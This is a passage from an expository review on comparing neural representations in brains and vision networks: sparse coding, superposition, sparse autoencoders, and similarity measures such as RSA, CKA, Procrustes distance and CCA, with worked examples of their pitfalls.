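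Whittington and colleagues proved this for linear codes of independent factors, and simulations of deeper networks behaved similarly. Removing either constraint brought the mixing back, and a penalty for sparse activity could not replace them. If Whittington and colleagues are right, AM neurons could align with separate factors whatever the visual system is learning to do. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) gives such constraints as a reason to keep studying single neurons, because the constraints can make a neuron's tuning reflect the algorithm.

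The task might also determine the axes. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) considers networks that are about as small as a hard task permits, and proves that if two of them are linearly similar in adjacent layers, their single units must match too. A beta-VAE and a face area are unlikely to meet these conditions exactly, but the theorem shows that units can match without an objective that rewards separate factors.

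Evidence from humans is compatible with disentangling but doesn't test it at the level of single neurons. Soulos and Isik (2024), in *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles of the human face processing network*, trained a FactorVAE with 24 latent coordinates on photographs of celebrities. They inspected the faces it generated and agreed on labels, such as smile, hairline or lighting, for 16 of the coordinates. They judged the other eight entangled. They then used a weighted sum of the coordinates to predict the response of each fMRI voxel in four people, who had each seen about 8,000 faces once and 20 test faces at least 40 times. In two face areas, the disentangled model predicted responses to the test faces about as well as an ordinary VAE, and both did better than VGG-Face. In a third area, no model was consistently above chance.

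In the fusiform face area, the coordinates for background, smile and skin tone each predicted responses to some extent, and so did an entangled one. The entangled coordinates also carried information about whose face it was, but apparently none that the labelled ones lacked. The labels make such a model easier to interpret than an ordinary VAE, but they don't show which axes the brain uses, because rotating the 24 coordinates would leave the best weighted sum unchanged.

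The same limit applies to *Brain2GAN* (Dado, Papale and colleagues, 2024), which used recordings from V1, V4 and IT in a macaque. The macaque viewed pictures made by StyleGAN, an image generator that converts a random vector z into a less entangled vector w before producing the picture. Weighted sums of the elements of w predicted the recordings better than weighted sums of the elements of z, for both faces and natural scenes. Since the generator computes w from z, w contains no information about the picture that z lacks, so its advantage must come from the format of that information.

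### Sparse coding and edge filters

A layer with d units can hold at most d features if each feature needs its own unit, or even just a direction perpendicular to all the others. Sparse coding removes this limit by assuming that few features are present at once. Bruno Olshausen and David Field (1996) introduced it to the study of vision. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) recounts that they used it to explain the receptive fields of simple cells, which are V1 neurons that respond to an edge of a certain orientation at a certain place.

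The model describes a small patch of an image, x, as a sum of patterns φᵢ from a dictionary, each multiplied by an activity aᵢ. In its now usual form, it minimises

‖x − Σ aᵢφᵢ‖² + λ Σ |aᵢ|.

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes activity. Every pattern has length 1, since otherwise the model could avoid the penalty by enlarging the patterns and shrinking the activities. Learning starts from random patterns. For each patch, the model finds the activities that minimize the sum of the two terms, then adjusts the patterns to reduce the remaining error. It repeats this over many thousands of patches from natural photographs.

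Edge-shaped patterns can describe natural images with little total activity, even though the formula has no term for edges. Suppose a patch contains a thin line 12 pixels long, each pixel with brightness 1. A dictionary of single pixels needs 12 active entries, and their activities add up to 12. A line-shaped pattern with unit norm has the value 1/√12 at each of those pixels, so one entry with activity √12, or about 3.5, gives the same patch. Contours are common in natural scenes, so patterns shaped like short pieces of contour reduce the total activity for many patches. A pattern that spreads over the whole patch, as principal components do, would need other patterns to cancel it beyond the ends of the contour.

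The learned patterns are localised and oriented, much like the receptive fields of simple cells. This is good evidence that the statistics of natural images, together with a penalty on activity, can produce such cells. It is less certain that V1 minimises such a penalty, because image classifiers also develop edge filters in their first layer without one.

### Three features in two units

Superposition applies the same idea to the activations of a network. To store three features in two units, we can give each feature a direction 120 degrees from the other two:

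v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the activation vector is (1, 0). Projecting it onto the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and replacing negative values with zero leaves the correct strengths, 1, 0 and 0. If the first two features are present, each with strength 1, the vector is (0.5, 0.87), and the same readout gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which identifies the right features but halves their strengths. If all three are present at equal strength, the directions cancel and the activations are zero.

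A better decoder assumes sparsity, meaning that few features are present at once. The vector (0.5, 0.87) could come from strengths of 1, 1 and 0, but also from 2, 2 and 1, or from 3, 3 and 2. Choosing the solution with the smallest total strength recovers the first set exactly. Compressed sensing extends this to large numbers of features. If at most k of n features are present at once, a random projection onto some multiple of k ln(n/k) units is almost always enough to recover them. For 5 out of 10,000 features, k ln(n/k) is about 38.

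Single units in such a layer are hard to interpret. In the example, the second unit rises with one feature and falls with another, and the first responds to all three. Interpretability researchers call this polysemanticity, and neuroscientists call it mixed selectivity. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) reports that weighted combinations of units were on average easier to interpret than single units, both in image networks and in recordings of neurons responding to pictures. We would expect this if features were directions that don't line up with the axes.

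Superposition also assumes that the directions of several features add up. Klindt and colleagues tested this with pictures of an elephant, a pink ball, and the two together. In a vision transformer, the sum of the first two activation vectors was close to the vector for the combined picture. The same held for real photographs of a dog, a cat and both animals, and in ten further examples. It did not hold for the raw pixels. The test covered only a few cases, and two objects side by side are easier to add than, for example, an object and the lamp that lights it.

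### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders apply dictionary learning to a network's activations. Given an activation vector h, the most basic version computes

z = max(0, Wₑh + bₑ), ĥ = W_d z + b_d,

and training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ. The columns of W_d are the dictionary, and z states how much of each entry is present. Unlike the autoencoders used for compression, this one has far more latent entries than inputs. With 768 activations and 16 times as many entries, the dictionary has 12,288. Whereas the original sparse coding model searches for the cheapest activities for every input, the encoder here estimates them in one step. In a common variant, called TopK, the encoder keeps only the k largest entries and needs no penalty.

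Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, trained such dictionaries on all 40 layers of the image network DINOv2. They looked for entries that stand for general categories, using WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings in a hierarchy. For each entry, they found the narrowest WordNet category containing all the image classes that activate it, then calculated the share of that category's classes that do so. This share was above 99% for 479 of the 491,520 dictionary entries, 6 of the same number of random vectors, and none of the 61,440 original units. In one late layer, entries responded to all the whales, all the woodwind instruments or all the warships in the set. Only about one entry in a thousand had such high coverage, but at that rate about 60 of the original units would have had it too.

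Finding out whether a network uses such entries again requires intervention. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) identifies entries in DINOv2 and in CLIP, a network trained on images with captions, and treats them as hypotheses to test by intervening.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of six vision models and searched the resulting dictionaries for the entry most similar to each fMRI voxel in eight people who had viewed thousands of natural scenes. The best similarity was 0.76, where 1 is a perfect match, but the average over voxels and people was only 0.24. Entries that matched voxels in areas selective for faces, bodies, scenes, words or food tended to respond to the same kinds of picture. For CLIP's vision transformer, the average was 0.23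 for the best single entry and 0.28 for a weighted sum fitted to each voxel, so one entry did nearly as well as the fitted model. The same search over the network's original units would be needed to tell whether this result is due to the dictionary.

Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, describes a method that breaks down neural recordings directly, without going through an artificial network. It models a neuron's activity as a sum of short response patterns, each occurring at its own times and strengths. The team used it to split the responses of dopamine neurons into parts that follow a stimulus's value and its salience, and to detect whisker stimulation from the activity of neurons in the thalamus. Ba notes that a person usually has to label the components, and asks whether they are the true ones.

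### What the dictionaries get wrong

Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, warn that sparse autoencoders trained on identical data can learn different dictionaries of features. If two runs produce different dictionaries for the same layer, at least one of them has not recovered the set of features the network itself uses, assuming there is one.

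The entries also depend on the size of the dictionary. An entry for dogs in a small dictionary may split into entries for separate breeds in a larger one, and the loss doesn't determine which level is right. Training can even produce a misleading division. Suppose that a layer has perpendicular directions for "dog" and "beagle", and that a picture of a beagle activates both with strength 1. Two separate entries incur a total penalty of 2. A single entry that points halfway between them reconstructs the activations equally well with an activity of only √2, or about 1.41. Training therefore favours the combined entry, and the "dog" entry is then inactive for beagles. Researchers call this absorption. Someone who inspected only the "dog" entry would conclude that the network doesn't treat beagles as dogs, although the exception comes from the sparse autoencoder.

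Interpretable entries are weaker evidence of learning than they seem. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that the scores researchers use to rate entries don't separate trained transformers from those with random weights. These scores therefore need an untrained network as a baseline, as probes do.

Raw activations are another useful baseline. Olson and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the dictionary entries and on the raw activations. Using the entries raised DINOv2's accuracy on ordinary photographs from 83.2% to 83.8%, but lowered it from 75.2% to 66.3% on paintings, cartoons and other artistic images. It also improved CLIP's accuracy on three of five test sets but reduced a ResNet's on all five. These results give little reason to think that the dictionary generally captures categories better than the layer itself, though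 it may still be useful for finding out what the layer contains.

### How superposition can hide a match

Two networks can store the same features but arrange them differently. Suppose each stores "dog", "cat" and "car" as directions in the activity of two units. One network spaces the directions evenly, 120 degrees apart. The other puts "dog" and "cat" at right angles and "car" opposite the midpoint between them. The similarity between a picture of a dog and a picture of a cat (the dot product of their vectors) is then −0.5 in the first network and 0 in the second, although a sparse decoder could recover all three features from either.

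Liu and colleagues worked out how much this can matter. Let z be a list of n independent features and let two networks store it in m units each, as Az and Bz. The similarity of stimuli i and j in the first network is

(Azᵢ)·(Azⱼ) = zᵢᵀ(AᵀA)zⱼ,

so it depends on the table AᵀA as well as on the features. Scores that compare similarity matrices, such as representational similarity analysis and centered kernel alignment, therefore also measure how much AᵀA resembles BᵀB. If A and B are independent and random, with entries drawn from a bell curve, the expected score is roughly m/(m + n + 1). For 1,000 features in 500 units this is 0.33, and for 1,000 features in 100 units it is 0.09, even though the two networks encode exactly the same features. Regression from one network's activations to the other's suffers in a similar way.

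In simulations, pairs of networks that shared only some of their features sometimes scored as more similar than pairs that shared all of them, because the pairs that shared all their features had compressed them more. When there were enough units for compressed sensing to work, sparse autoencoders trained on the activations alone recovered most of the similarity lost to compression.

For real networks the evidence is less clear. Liu and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on pairs of vision models, including DINO and CLIP. In most cases, one model's sparse code predicted the other model's activations better than the first model's raw activations did, as would happen under superposition. But they trained the two autoencoders together, with a loss that rewarded each code for reconstructing the other model's activations, so some of the improvement could come from that training. The sparse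 codes also had twice as many coordinates as the activations, which gave the regression more predictors.

The calculation also assumes that the two systems mix their features independently, which seems only partly true of brains. Liu and colleagues note that tuning is strikingly similar across individuals and species, from edge-selective cells in V1 to face cells, and take this to suggest that some prominent features reliably have their own neurons. For those features, comparing raw responses should hide much less.

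## Comparing two systems by the geometry of their responses

Suppose we show a monkey and a neural network the same 1,000 photographs, and record 300 neurons in the monkey and 2,048 units in the network. This gives us two tables, X and Y, with one row for each photograph and one column for each neuron or unit. The rows of the two tables correspond, but we don't know which unit, if any, corresponds to a given neuron.

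The difficulty arises even with two copies of one network. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) points out that if we shuffle the units of one copy and subtract its table from the other's, the difference is large, although the copies do the same thing. Finding the best one-to-one pairing of units solves this, but only if both systems divide the information among their units in the same way. *Soft Matching Distance* relaxes the pairing to handle systems of different sizes, but it still compares the tuning of single units. An fMRI voxel pools so many neurons that a network may have no single unit that matches it.

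A similarity matrix lets us compare two systems without matching their units. Its entry for stimuli i and j is the dot product of their activation vectors, so K = XXᵀ. Each entry is a sum over units, so the order of the units doesn't matter. Both systems therefore yield a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix whose rows and columns correspond to the same photographs, and we can compare the two matrices entry by entry. However, the matrix no longer shows how any single unit responded.

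### Representational similarity analysis, step by step

Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, Marieke Mur and Peter Bandettini developed this idea in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) to relate brain recordings, behaviour and computational models. Their method uses dissimilarities instead of similarities.

1. Show the same stimuli to both systems and record a response pattern for each stimulus.
2. For every pair of stimuli, calculate how much the two patterns differ. A common measure is 1 minus their correlation across units. As MRC CBU's *We can connect the branches of systems neuroscience* explains, this is 0 for perfectly correlated patterns, 1 for uncorrelated ones and 2 for exact opposites.
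3. Arrange the results in a dissimilarity matrix. It is symmetric and has zeros on its diagonal, so n stimuli give n(n − 1)/2 separate values.
4. Correlate one system's values with the other's. RSA traditionally uses Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the dissimilarities.
5. Estimate the uncertainty. Shuffling the stimulus labels of one matrix many times shows what scores chance alone produces, and resampling the data shows how much the score would vary.

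For example, suppose a layer of four units responds to a dog with (4, 3, 1, 0), to a cat with (3, 4, 0, 1) and to a car with (0, 1, 3, 4). The correlations are 0.8 for dog and cat, −1 for dog and car, and −0.8 for cat and car. Subtracting each from 1 gives dissimilarities of 0.2, 2 and 1.8. If a brain area gives 0.4, 1.1 and 1.3 for the same pairs, the dog and cat are the closest pair in both systems, but the car is furthest from the dog in the layer and from the cat in the brain area. The rank correlation between the two sets of dissimilarities is 0.5.

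The method can compare systems that share neither units nor recording methods. MRC CBU's *Object representations match closely between man and monkey* summarises a comparison of the inferior temporal cortex in the two species, based on electrode recordings in monkeys and fMRI in people. For each of the 92 stimuli, the researchers correlated its 91 dissimilarities to the other stimuli between the two species. This showed which stimuli the species encode least alike.

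Noise can distort the dissimilarities in step 2, depending on the measure used. If two stimuli produce no response beyond noise, their patterns have a correlation near 0 and therefore a dissimilarity near 1, although nobody could use the recordings to tell the stimuli apart. Noise also makes ordinary distances too large on average. If every stimulus was shown in two sessions, an experimenter can correct this by multiplying the difference between two patterns in one session by their difference in the other. This works because the true difference recurs in both sessions, while independent noise averages out to zero.

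### Linear CKA

In machine learning, the most popular score of this kind is linear centered kernel alignment, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing networks. After subtracting each unit's average from its column, one computes

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of A. YᵀX has an entry for every pair of units, one from each system, so the formula appears to compare units. But its numerator can also be written as a sum over pairs of stimuli:

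‖YᵀX‖² = Σᵢⱼ (XXᵀ)ᵢⱼ (YYᵀ)ᵢⱼ.

CKA is therefore the cosine of the angle between the two centered similarity matrices, with each matrix treated as one long vector. It is 1 when the matrices are proportional.

Rotating a latent space doesn't affect CKA, because it leaves all dot products unchanged. Neither does multiplying every activation by the same number, which cancels out of the fraction, but stretching a single direction does change CKA. Arguably it shouldn't, because the next layer could undo the stretch, or any other invertible linear map, by adjusting its weights. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is unaffected by all such maps. It looks for weighted sums of one system's units that correlate as strongly as possible with weighted sums of the other's.

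Kornblith and colleagues proved that a measure that allows every linear map fails when a layer has at least as many units as there are stimuli. For example, if three points in three dimensions do not lie in a plane through the origin, some linear map takes them to any other three such points, so the measure cannot distinguish the two arrangements. The early stage of ResNet-50 has 802,816 activations for each photograph, so CCA would need more photographs than that. Kornblith and colleagues also found that the activations of networks trained from different starting weights vary most along similar directions. The relative amount of variation along each direction is thus a reproducible property of trained networks, but CCA discards it.

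*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) shows that CKA can also be interpreted in terms of decoding. Its argument starts with a task that assigns a target number to every stimulus, giving a list z. The linear readout that best matches z, with a penalty on large weights, has weights proportional to Xᵀz, so it outputs a multiple of XXᵀz. The other system's readout outputs a multiple of YYᵀz. If the targets are random and independent, the average dot product of the two outputs is proportional to the numerator of CKA. The score therefore measures how well the two systems' best readouts agree, averaged over random tasks. Penalizing the readout's activity instead of its weights leads to CCA.

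Most random tasks, such as telling one arbitrary half of the photographs from the other, are useless. Two systems could match on everything an animal needs to know and still have a moderate CKA. Harvey and colleagues suggest that researchers with a specific hypothesis could instead compare the readouts for one chosen task.

### Procrustes distance

Procrustes distance compares the two clouds of points directly. One cloud stays fixed while the other turns until the two fit as closely as possible:

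d(X, Y) = min ‖X − YQ‖,

where the minimum is over all rotations and reflections Q, and every column of X and Y has an average of zero. If one system has fewer units, one can add columns of zeros to its table. An angular version also disregards overall scale. It is the smallest angle between X and YQ when we read both tables as long lists.

| Measure | Changes that leave it the same | What it tests |
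|---|---|---|
| One-to-one matching of units | Reordering units | Whether the systems have units with the same tuning |
| Procrustes distance | Rotation, reflection; also scaling in the angular version | How closely the two clouds of points fit after turning |
| Linear CKA, and RSA with squared distances | Rotation, reflection, scaling | Whether the same pairs of stimuli are close together |
| CCA | Any invertible linear map | Whether weighted sums can extract the same information |

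RSA with correlations fits this table only roughly. A correlation subtracts each pattern's average over the units, and rotating the axes changes that average.

To see how much the choice of measure matters, let position p and lighting l again vary independently with equal variance. Network A has activations (p, l) and network B has (10p, l). CCA gives them a perfect score of 1, because both factors are linearly decodable from both networks. CKA is 0.71, and the cosine of the Procrustes angle is 0.77. Network C has only 10p, so it has lost the lighting. Between B and C, CKA is 100/√10,001, or 0.99995, which corresponds to an angle of 0.6 degrees, while the Procrustes angle is 5.7 degrees. Both scores are close to a perfect match, but CKA is closer because it squares the sizes of the directions and so gives even less weight to the small ones. Harvey and colleagues proved more generally that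 a small Procrustes distance guarantees that the best readouts are close on average, but the converse does not hold.

### When RSA and CKA coincide

Alex Williams, a neuroscientist at New York University, argues in The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* that many of the more than 30 methods in use are close relatives. RSA and CKA are his main example. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, gives the exact conditions. RSA must use squared distances and compare the two matrices by their cosine, and it must center the matrices first. The squared distance between two stimuli is

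Dᵢⱼ = Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ.

Centering a matrix means subtracting the average of each row and each column and adding back the overall average. Kᵢᵢ is constant along row i and Kⱼⱼ is constant along column j, so centering removes both and leaves −2 times the centered K. The factor of −2 occurs in both systems and cancels from the cosine, so the result is linear CKA.

Without centering, the results can differ a great deal. Suppose one network places three stimuli on a line at 1, −1 and 0, and another places them at 1, 1 and −2. The dot product of these lists is 0, so CKA is 0. The squared distances are 4, 1 and 1 in one network and 0, 9 and 9 in the other. Their cosine is 18/(√18 × √162) = 1/3, which Williams notes is the lowest value possible for three points in a plane. Their rank correlation, the traditional choice for RSA, is −1, because the pair that is furthest apart in one network is closest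 in the other. Only the last step of the analysis differs between these three scores. Williams considers the inflated minimum of 1/3 a point in favour of centering, but says the question needs more research.

The equivalence extends to some nonlinear versions. CKA can replace the dot product with exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/ℓ), where ℓ sets a length scale. This is equivalent to centered RSA on distances that level off when large, so the score depends mainly on which stimuli are near neighbours. Kornblith and colleagues found that the nonlinear version gave similar results to linear CKA in most of their experiments.

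### From a score to a distance

A true metric is a distance that is symmetric (the same in both directions), is zero only for systems that count as equivalent, and obeys the triangle inequality. The triangle inequality means that the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. Regression scores are not symmetric, since one system may predict another well but not the reverse. RSA and CKA are symmetric, but Williams and colleagues point out that they do not satisfy the triangle inequality.

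Suppose network A encodes only position, network B encodes position and lighting with one unit for each, and network C encodes only lighting. CKA is 1/√2, or 0.71, between A and B and between B and C, and 0 between A and C. If we use 1 − CKA as a distance, A and C are 1 apart, but the route through B is only 0.29 + 0.29 = 0.58 long, which violates the triangle inequality. The angle whose cosine is CKA avoids this problem, since it is 45 degrees from A to B, 45 from B to C and 90 from A to C.

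The triangle inequality matters most in studies that compare many systems at once. A clustering method that groups A with B, and B with C, assumes that A and C can't be very far apart. Procrustes distance supports this assumption because it obeys the triangle inequality, and *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023) shows that the inequality still holds for networks of different sizes. Using metrics of this family, Williams and colleagues placed areas of the mouse visual cortex in a common space and predicted each area's rank in the anatomical hierarchy from its responses to images.

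### Four units on a ring

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, show that two codes can work equally well and still have different similarity matrices. In their example, four units encode a direction x on a circle. Unit i responds by

hᵢ(x) = max(0, cos(x − θᵢ)),

so it is most active at its preferred direction θᵢ and silent for directions 90 degrees or more away. The preferred directions are 90 degrees apart, at φ, φ + 90, φ + 180 and φ + 270. The offset φ is arbitrary if no direction on the circle is special. The table shows the activations for four stimuli with an offset of 0 and with one of 45 degrees.

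| Stimulus | Unshifted code (φ = 0°) | Shifted code (φ = 45°) |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.71, 0, 0, 0.71 |
| 90° | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.71, 0.71, 0, 0 |
| 180° | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0.71, 0.71, 0 |
| 270° | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0.71, 0.71 |

In both codes, each stimulus has a similarity of 1 with itself and 0 with the opposite stimulus. Neighbouring stimuli share no active unit in the unshifted code, so their similarity is 0. In the shifted code they share one, so their similarity is 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.5.

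A linear readout nevertheless recovers the direction perfectly from either code. It represents each unit as an arrow in the unit's preferred direction, with a length equal to its activation, and adds the arrows. For the stimulus at 0 degrees, the shifted code gives two arrows of length 0.71, one at 45 degrees and one at −45. Their vertical parts cancel and their horizontal parts add up to 1, so the sum points to 0 degrees. This works for every direction and every offset, as long as the readout's arrows shift with the units.

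To compute CKA, we center both matrices. The rows of the unshifted matrix contain 1, 0, 0, 0 in some order and average 0.25, so centering turns the first row into 0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25. The first row of the shifted matrix is 1, 0.5, 0, 0.5, which becomes 0.5, 0, −0.5, 0. The products of matching entries add up to 0.375 + 0.125 = 0.5 per row, or 2 over four rows. The squared entries add up to 3 for the unshifted matrix and 2 for the shifted one. CKA is therefore 2/√(3 × 2), or about 0.82. Procrustes distance shows the same discrepancy, because the cosine of its angle is also 0.82. A rank correlation cannot be computed, because all pairs of stimuli are equally far apart in the unshifted code.

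The decoding interpretation of CKA explains the score of 0.82. Once we subtract averages, four stimuli allow three independent tasks: telling left from right, up from down, and the horizontal pair (0 and 180 degrees) from the vertical pair (90 and 270). The two codes agree completely on the first two tasks. A linear readout of the unshifted code can do the third by adding units 1 and 3 and subtracting units 2 and 4. No linear readout of the shifted code can do it, because every unit is active for one horizontal and one vertical stimulus, so any weighted sum has the same average for both pairs. For stimuli at 45, 135, 225 and 315 degrees, the advantage is reversed. Whether this difference matters therefore depends on whether later processing treats particular directions as special. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth likewise limit their claim of equivalence to tasks that respect the symmetry of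 the stimuli.

The similarity matrix stays fixed under a shift only if some rotation or reflection O of the latent space has the same effect on every activation vector:

h(x − φ) = O h(x) for all x,

where O may depend on the shift φ but not on the stimulus x. This is the equivariance condition from the symmetry-based definition of disentanglement, with the added requirement that the matching transformation preserve distances. Without rectification (the replacement of negative values by zero), the four units would meet it. The similarity of two directions would be 2cos(x − x′) whatever the offset, and shifting the tiling would simply rotate the cloud of points. With rectification, the activation vectors of neighbouring stimuli are at right angles in the unshifted code and 60 degrees apart in the shifted one, and no rotation can change an angle.

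More units reduce the effect. When the number of units n is a multiple of four and each still covers half the circle, the normalised similarity varies with the offset by at most (2/n) tan(π/n). This bound is 0.5 for 4 units, 0.10 for 8 and 0.02 for 16. But narrower tuning brings the effect back, and training can reduce the effective number of units. In some simulations, 15 units aligned with only four directions, and in others a penalty on activity left only four units active.

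Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also trained 1,000 small autoencoders on 180 rotated versions of one handwritten Japanese character. The hidden units tiled the range of rotations, with a different offset in each network. Reconstruction error had no clear relation to the offset (a correlation of 0.03), but the CKA between two networks fell steadily as their offsets diverged (a correlation of −0.91). In standard image models, including DINOv2, similarity matrices also changed when the image was rotated. This shows that the effect can occur in large networks, but not that it is common there. These models may well use an image's orientation to recognise its contents.

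### Similarity inherited from the inputs

Scores can also be too high. Two photographs with similar pixels usually produce similar activations in an early layer, whatever its weights, so the same pairs of photographs tend to come out similar in any two networks. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) made two random networks by adding separate draws of strong random noise to all the weights of a trained ResNet-18. On 20 small photographs, the first layers of these networks had a CKA of 0.99, while the trained network and a version of it trained further on similar photographs had a CKA of only 0.95.

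Their correction subtracts the part of each similarity matrix that the inputs predict:

K′ = K − αK⁰,

where K⁰ is the similarity matrix of the raw inputs and α is the number that makes the remainder K′ as small as possible. They then compute CKA from the remainders, after an adjustment that turns them back into valid similarity matrices. The score of the random pair fell to 0.43, and that of the trained pair to 0.72.

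In a larger test, they checked whether networks trained on two different photograph collections scored higher than pairs of random networks. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, ordinary CKA identified 0% or 28% of the trained pairs, depending on how the team randomised the weights, while the corrected version identified all of them. From the fifth block onwards, both versions identified almost none, so the correction helps mainly in early layers. The low rate in later layers may not be a flaw in the method, since networks trained on different categories could really differ there.

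The correction can also remove what one wants to measure. For the four stimuli on the ring, the input similarities are 1 for identical stimuli, 0 for neighbours and −1 for opposites. The centered matrix of the shifted code is exactly half the matrix of these similarities, so the correction reduces it to zero and the corrected CKA is 0/0. Yet a readout can recover the direction perfectly from the shifted code. The corrected score measures how far two systems agree beyond what the inputs would produce anyway, which is useful for deciding whether training made two networks alike. It is much less useful for a sensory code whose function may be to preserve the layout of its inputs. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth show that the correction does not generally remove the effect of the offset either.

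Scores also depend on how much of a system we record. In *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) found that the usual estimates of CKA correct for a limited number of stimuli but not for a limited number of neurons. This can bias the estimates considerably in typical experiments, so it is risky to compare a score based on 300 recorded neurons with one based on all the units of a layer. When two artificial networks are compared, their width and depth can also inflate the score.

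### Which measures tell systems apart

One way to choose among measures is to test them on systems whose relations we already know. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Integrated representational signatures strengthen specificity in brains and models*, did this with 35 vision networks from six families, which differed in architecture or in whether training used labels. All had learned from the same photographs. A good measure should give high scores within a family and low ones between families. They summarised this as d′, the difference between the average score within families and the average between them, divided by the typical spread of the scores. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, report these values:

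| Measure | d′ between network families |
|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | 3.91 |
| Soft matching of units | 3.59 |
| Procrustes alignment | 2.96 |
| Linear regression | 2.09 |
| Two variants of CCA | 1.55 and 1.02 |

The pattern was similar for fMRI responses to 1,000 natural scenes in ten visual regions of four people. In this test, a good measure should match the same region across people and separate different regions. Wu and colleagues left out CCA because there were more voxels than stimuli, which inflated CCA's scores, as expected from the theorem of Kornblith and colleagues.

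Among the measures that fit one system to the other, those that allow fewer kinds of transformation separated the families better. A likely reason is that families encode much of the same linearly decodable information but arrange it differently. Flexibility cannot explain the whole ranking, because CKA did clearly better than Procrustes alignment even though both disregard the same rotations. CKA may have benefited from giving more weight to the directions with the most variance and from needing no fitting, whereas the team fitted each Procrustes rotation on some images and tested it on others.

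A high d′ also doesn't make a measure best for every purpose. A measure can raise its d′ by detecting any feature that helps identify a network's family, including features that make no difference to what the network can do. Someone who wants to know whether two networks provide the same information to a linear readout may prefer a measure that ignores such features. In *Mind over metrics*, Williams therefore advises researchers to report several measures instead of ranking models by one.

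Wu and colleagues also combined the measures. They turned each measure's scores into a network of links between similar systems, then repeatedly updated each network using the average of the others, which strengthens links that several measures support. The combined score reached a d′ of 12.42 for network families and 21.45 for brain regions, the latter nearly five times that of the best single measure. Simply averaging the scores worked much less well. But the updating also strengthens links between systems that share neighbours, which would tighten clusters even if the measures all carried the same information. Applying the same kind of updating to RSA scores alone would show how much of the gain comes from combining different measures.

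## Why similar representations need not mean similar computation

Researchers seldom want a similarity score for its own sake. When a network layer and a brain area arrange the same photographs alike, they hope to conclude that the two systems process images alike. Written out, the argument is:

1. The two systems have similar geometry.
2. A system's geometry reflects what it computes.
3. Therefore, the two systems compute alike.

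Measurement can support the first premise, although the example of four units on a ring shows that an arbitrary offset can lower a similarity score. The second premise is weaker, and it has to hold in both directions. If systems with the same function can have different geometries, a low score doesn't show that two systems compute differently. A high score also doesn't establish similar computation if systems with different functions can share a geometry.

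### Trading weights between layers

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, showed that the premise fails in both directions for about the simplest network with a hidden layer. It has two layers of weights and no nonlinearity, so the hidden activations are h = W₁x and the output is y = W₂W₁x. Choose any invertible matrix Q, then replace W₁ by QW₁ and W₂ by W₂Q⁻¹. The output becomes

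W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x = W₂W₁x,

which is what it was before, but the hidden activations are now Qh.

Suppose the inputs are an object's position p and the lighting l, and the network passes both on unchanged, so W₁ and W₂ are identity matrices. Let Q = diag(10, 1), which multiplies the first hidden unit by 10 and leaves the second alone. The new second layer multiplies the first unit by 0.1 to undo this. Take three scenes with (p, l) equal to (0, 0) for A, (1, 0) for B and (0, 2) for C.

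| Pair of scenes | Distance in the original hidden layer | Distance after applying Q |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 10 |
| A and C | 2 | 2 |
| B and C | 2.24 | 10.20 |

A was closest to B but is now closest to C. The rank correlation between the two columns is only 0.5, although the two networks give the same output for every possible input.

Conversely, suppose a second network has the same W₁ but uses −W₂ in place of W₂. The two networks' hidden layers are identical, so every similarity measure gives a perfect score, but every output of the second network has the wrong sign. A robot that used those outputs to reach for the object would reach to the wrong side.

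A network with spare hidden units has even more freedom, because its first layer can encode parts of the input that the task doesn't need, as long as the second layer ignores them or cancels them out. For a task that assigns items to places in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues found weights that solve it perfectly while the hidden representations form the shape of an elephant. The similarity matrix was highly structured but unrelated to the hierarchy. In a trained classifier of handwritten digits with a rectified hidden layer, they also reshaped the activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing any predicted labels in the training set.

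The elephants appeared only because the researchers searched for them. Before they altered the digit classifier, its similarity matrix reflected the ten classes. The examples therefore prove that a network's function doesn't determine its geometry, but they don't show how often ordinary training produces a misleading geometry.

Network simulations help make sense of representational drift, in which an animal's neurons change their responses to a familiar stimulus over time while its behaviour stays stable. When Braun and colleagues let a network's weights keep changing among values that solved its task perfectly, a linear decoder fitted at the start soon failed, although the network's output never changed. In the same simulations, how well one network's hidden layer predicted another's by regression depended mainly on whether the first layer also encoded irrelevant features, and less on whether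 the two networks computed the same function.

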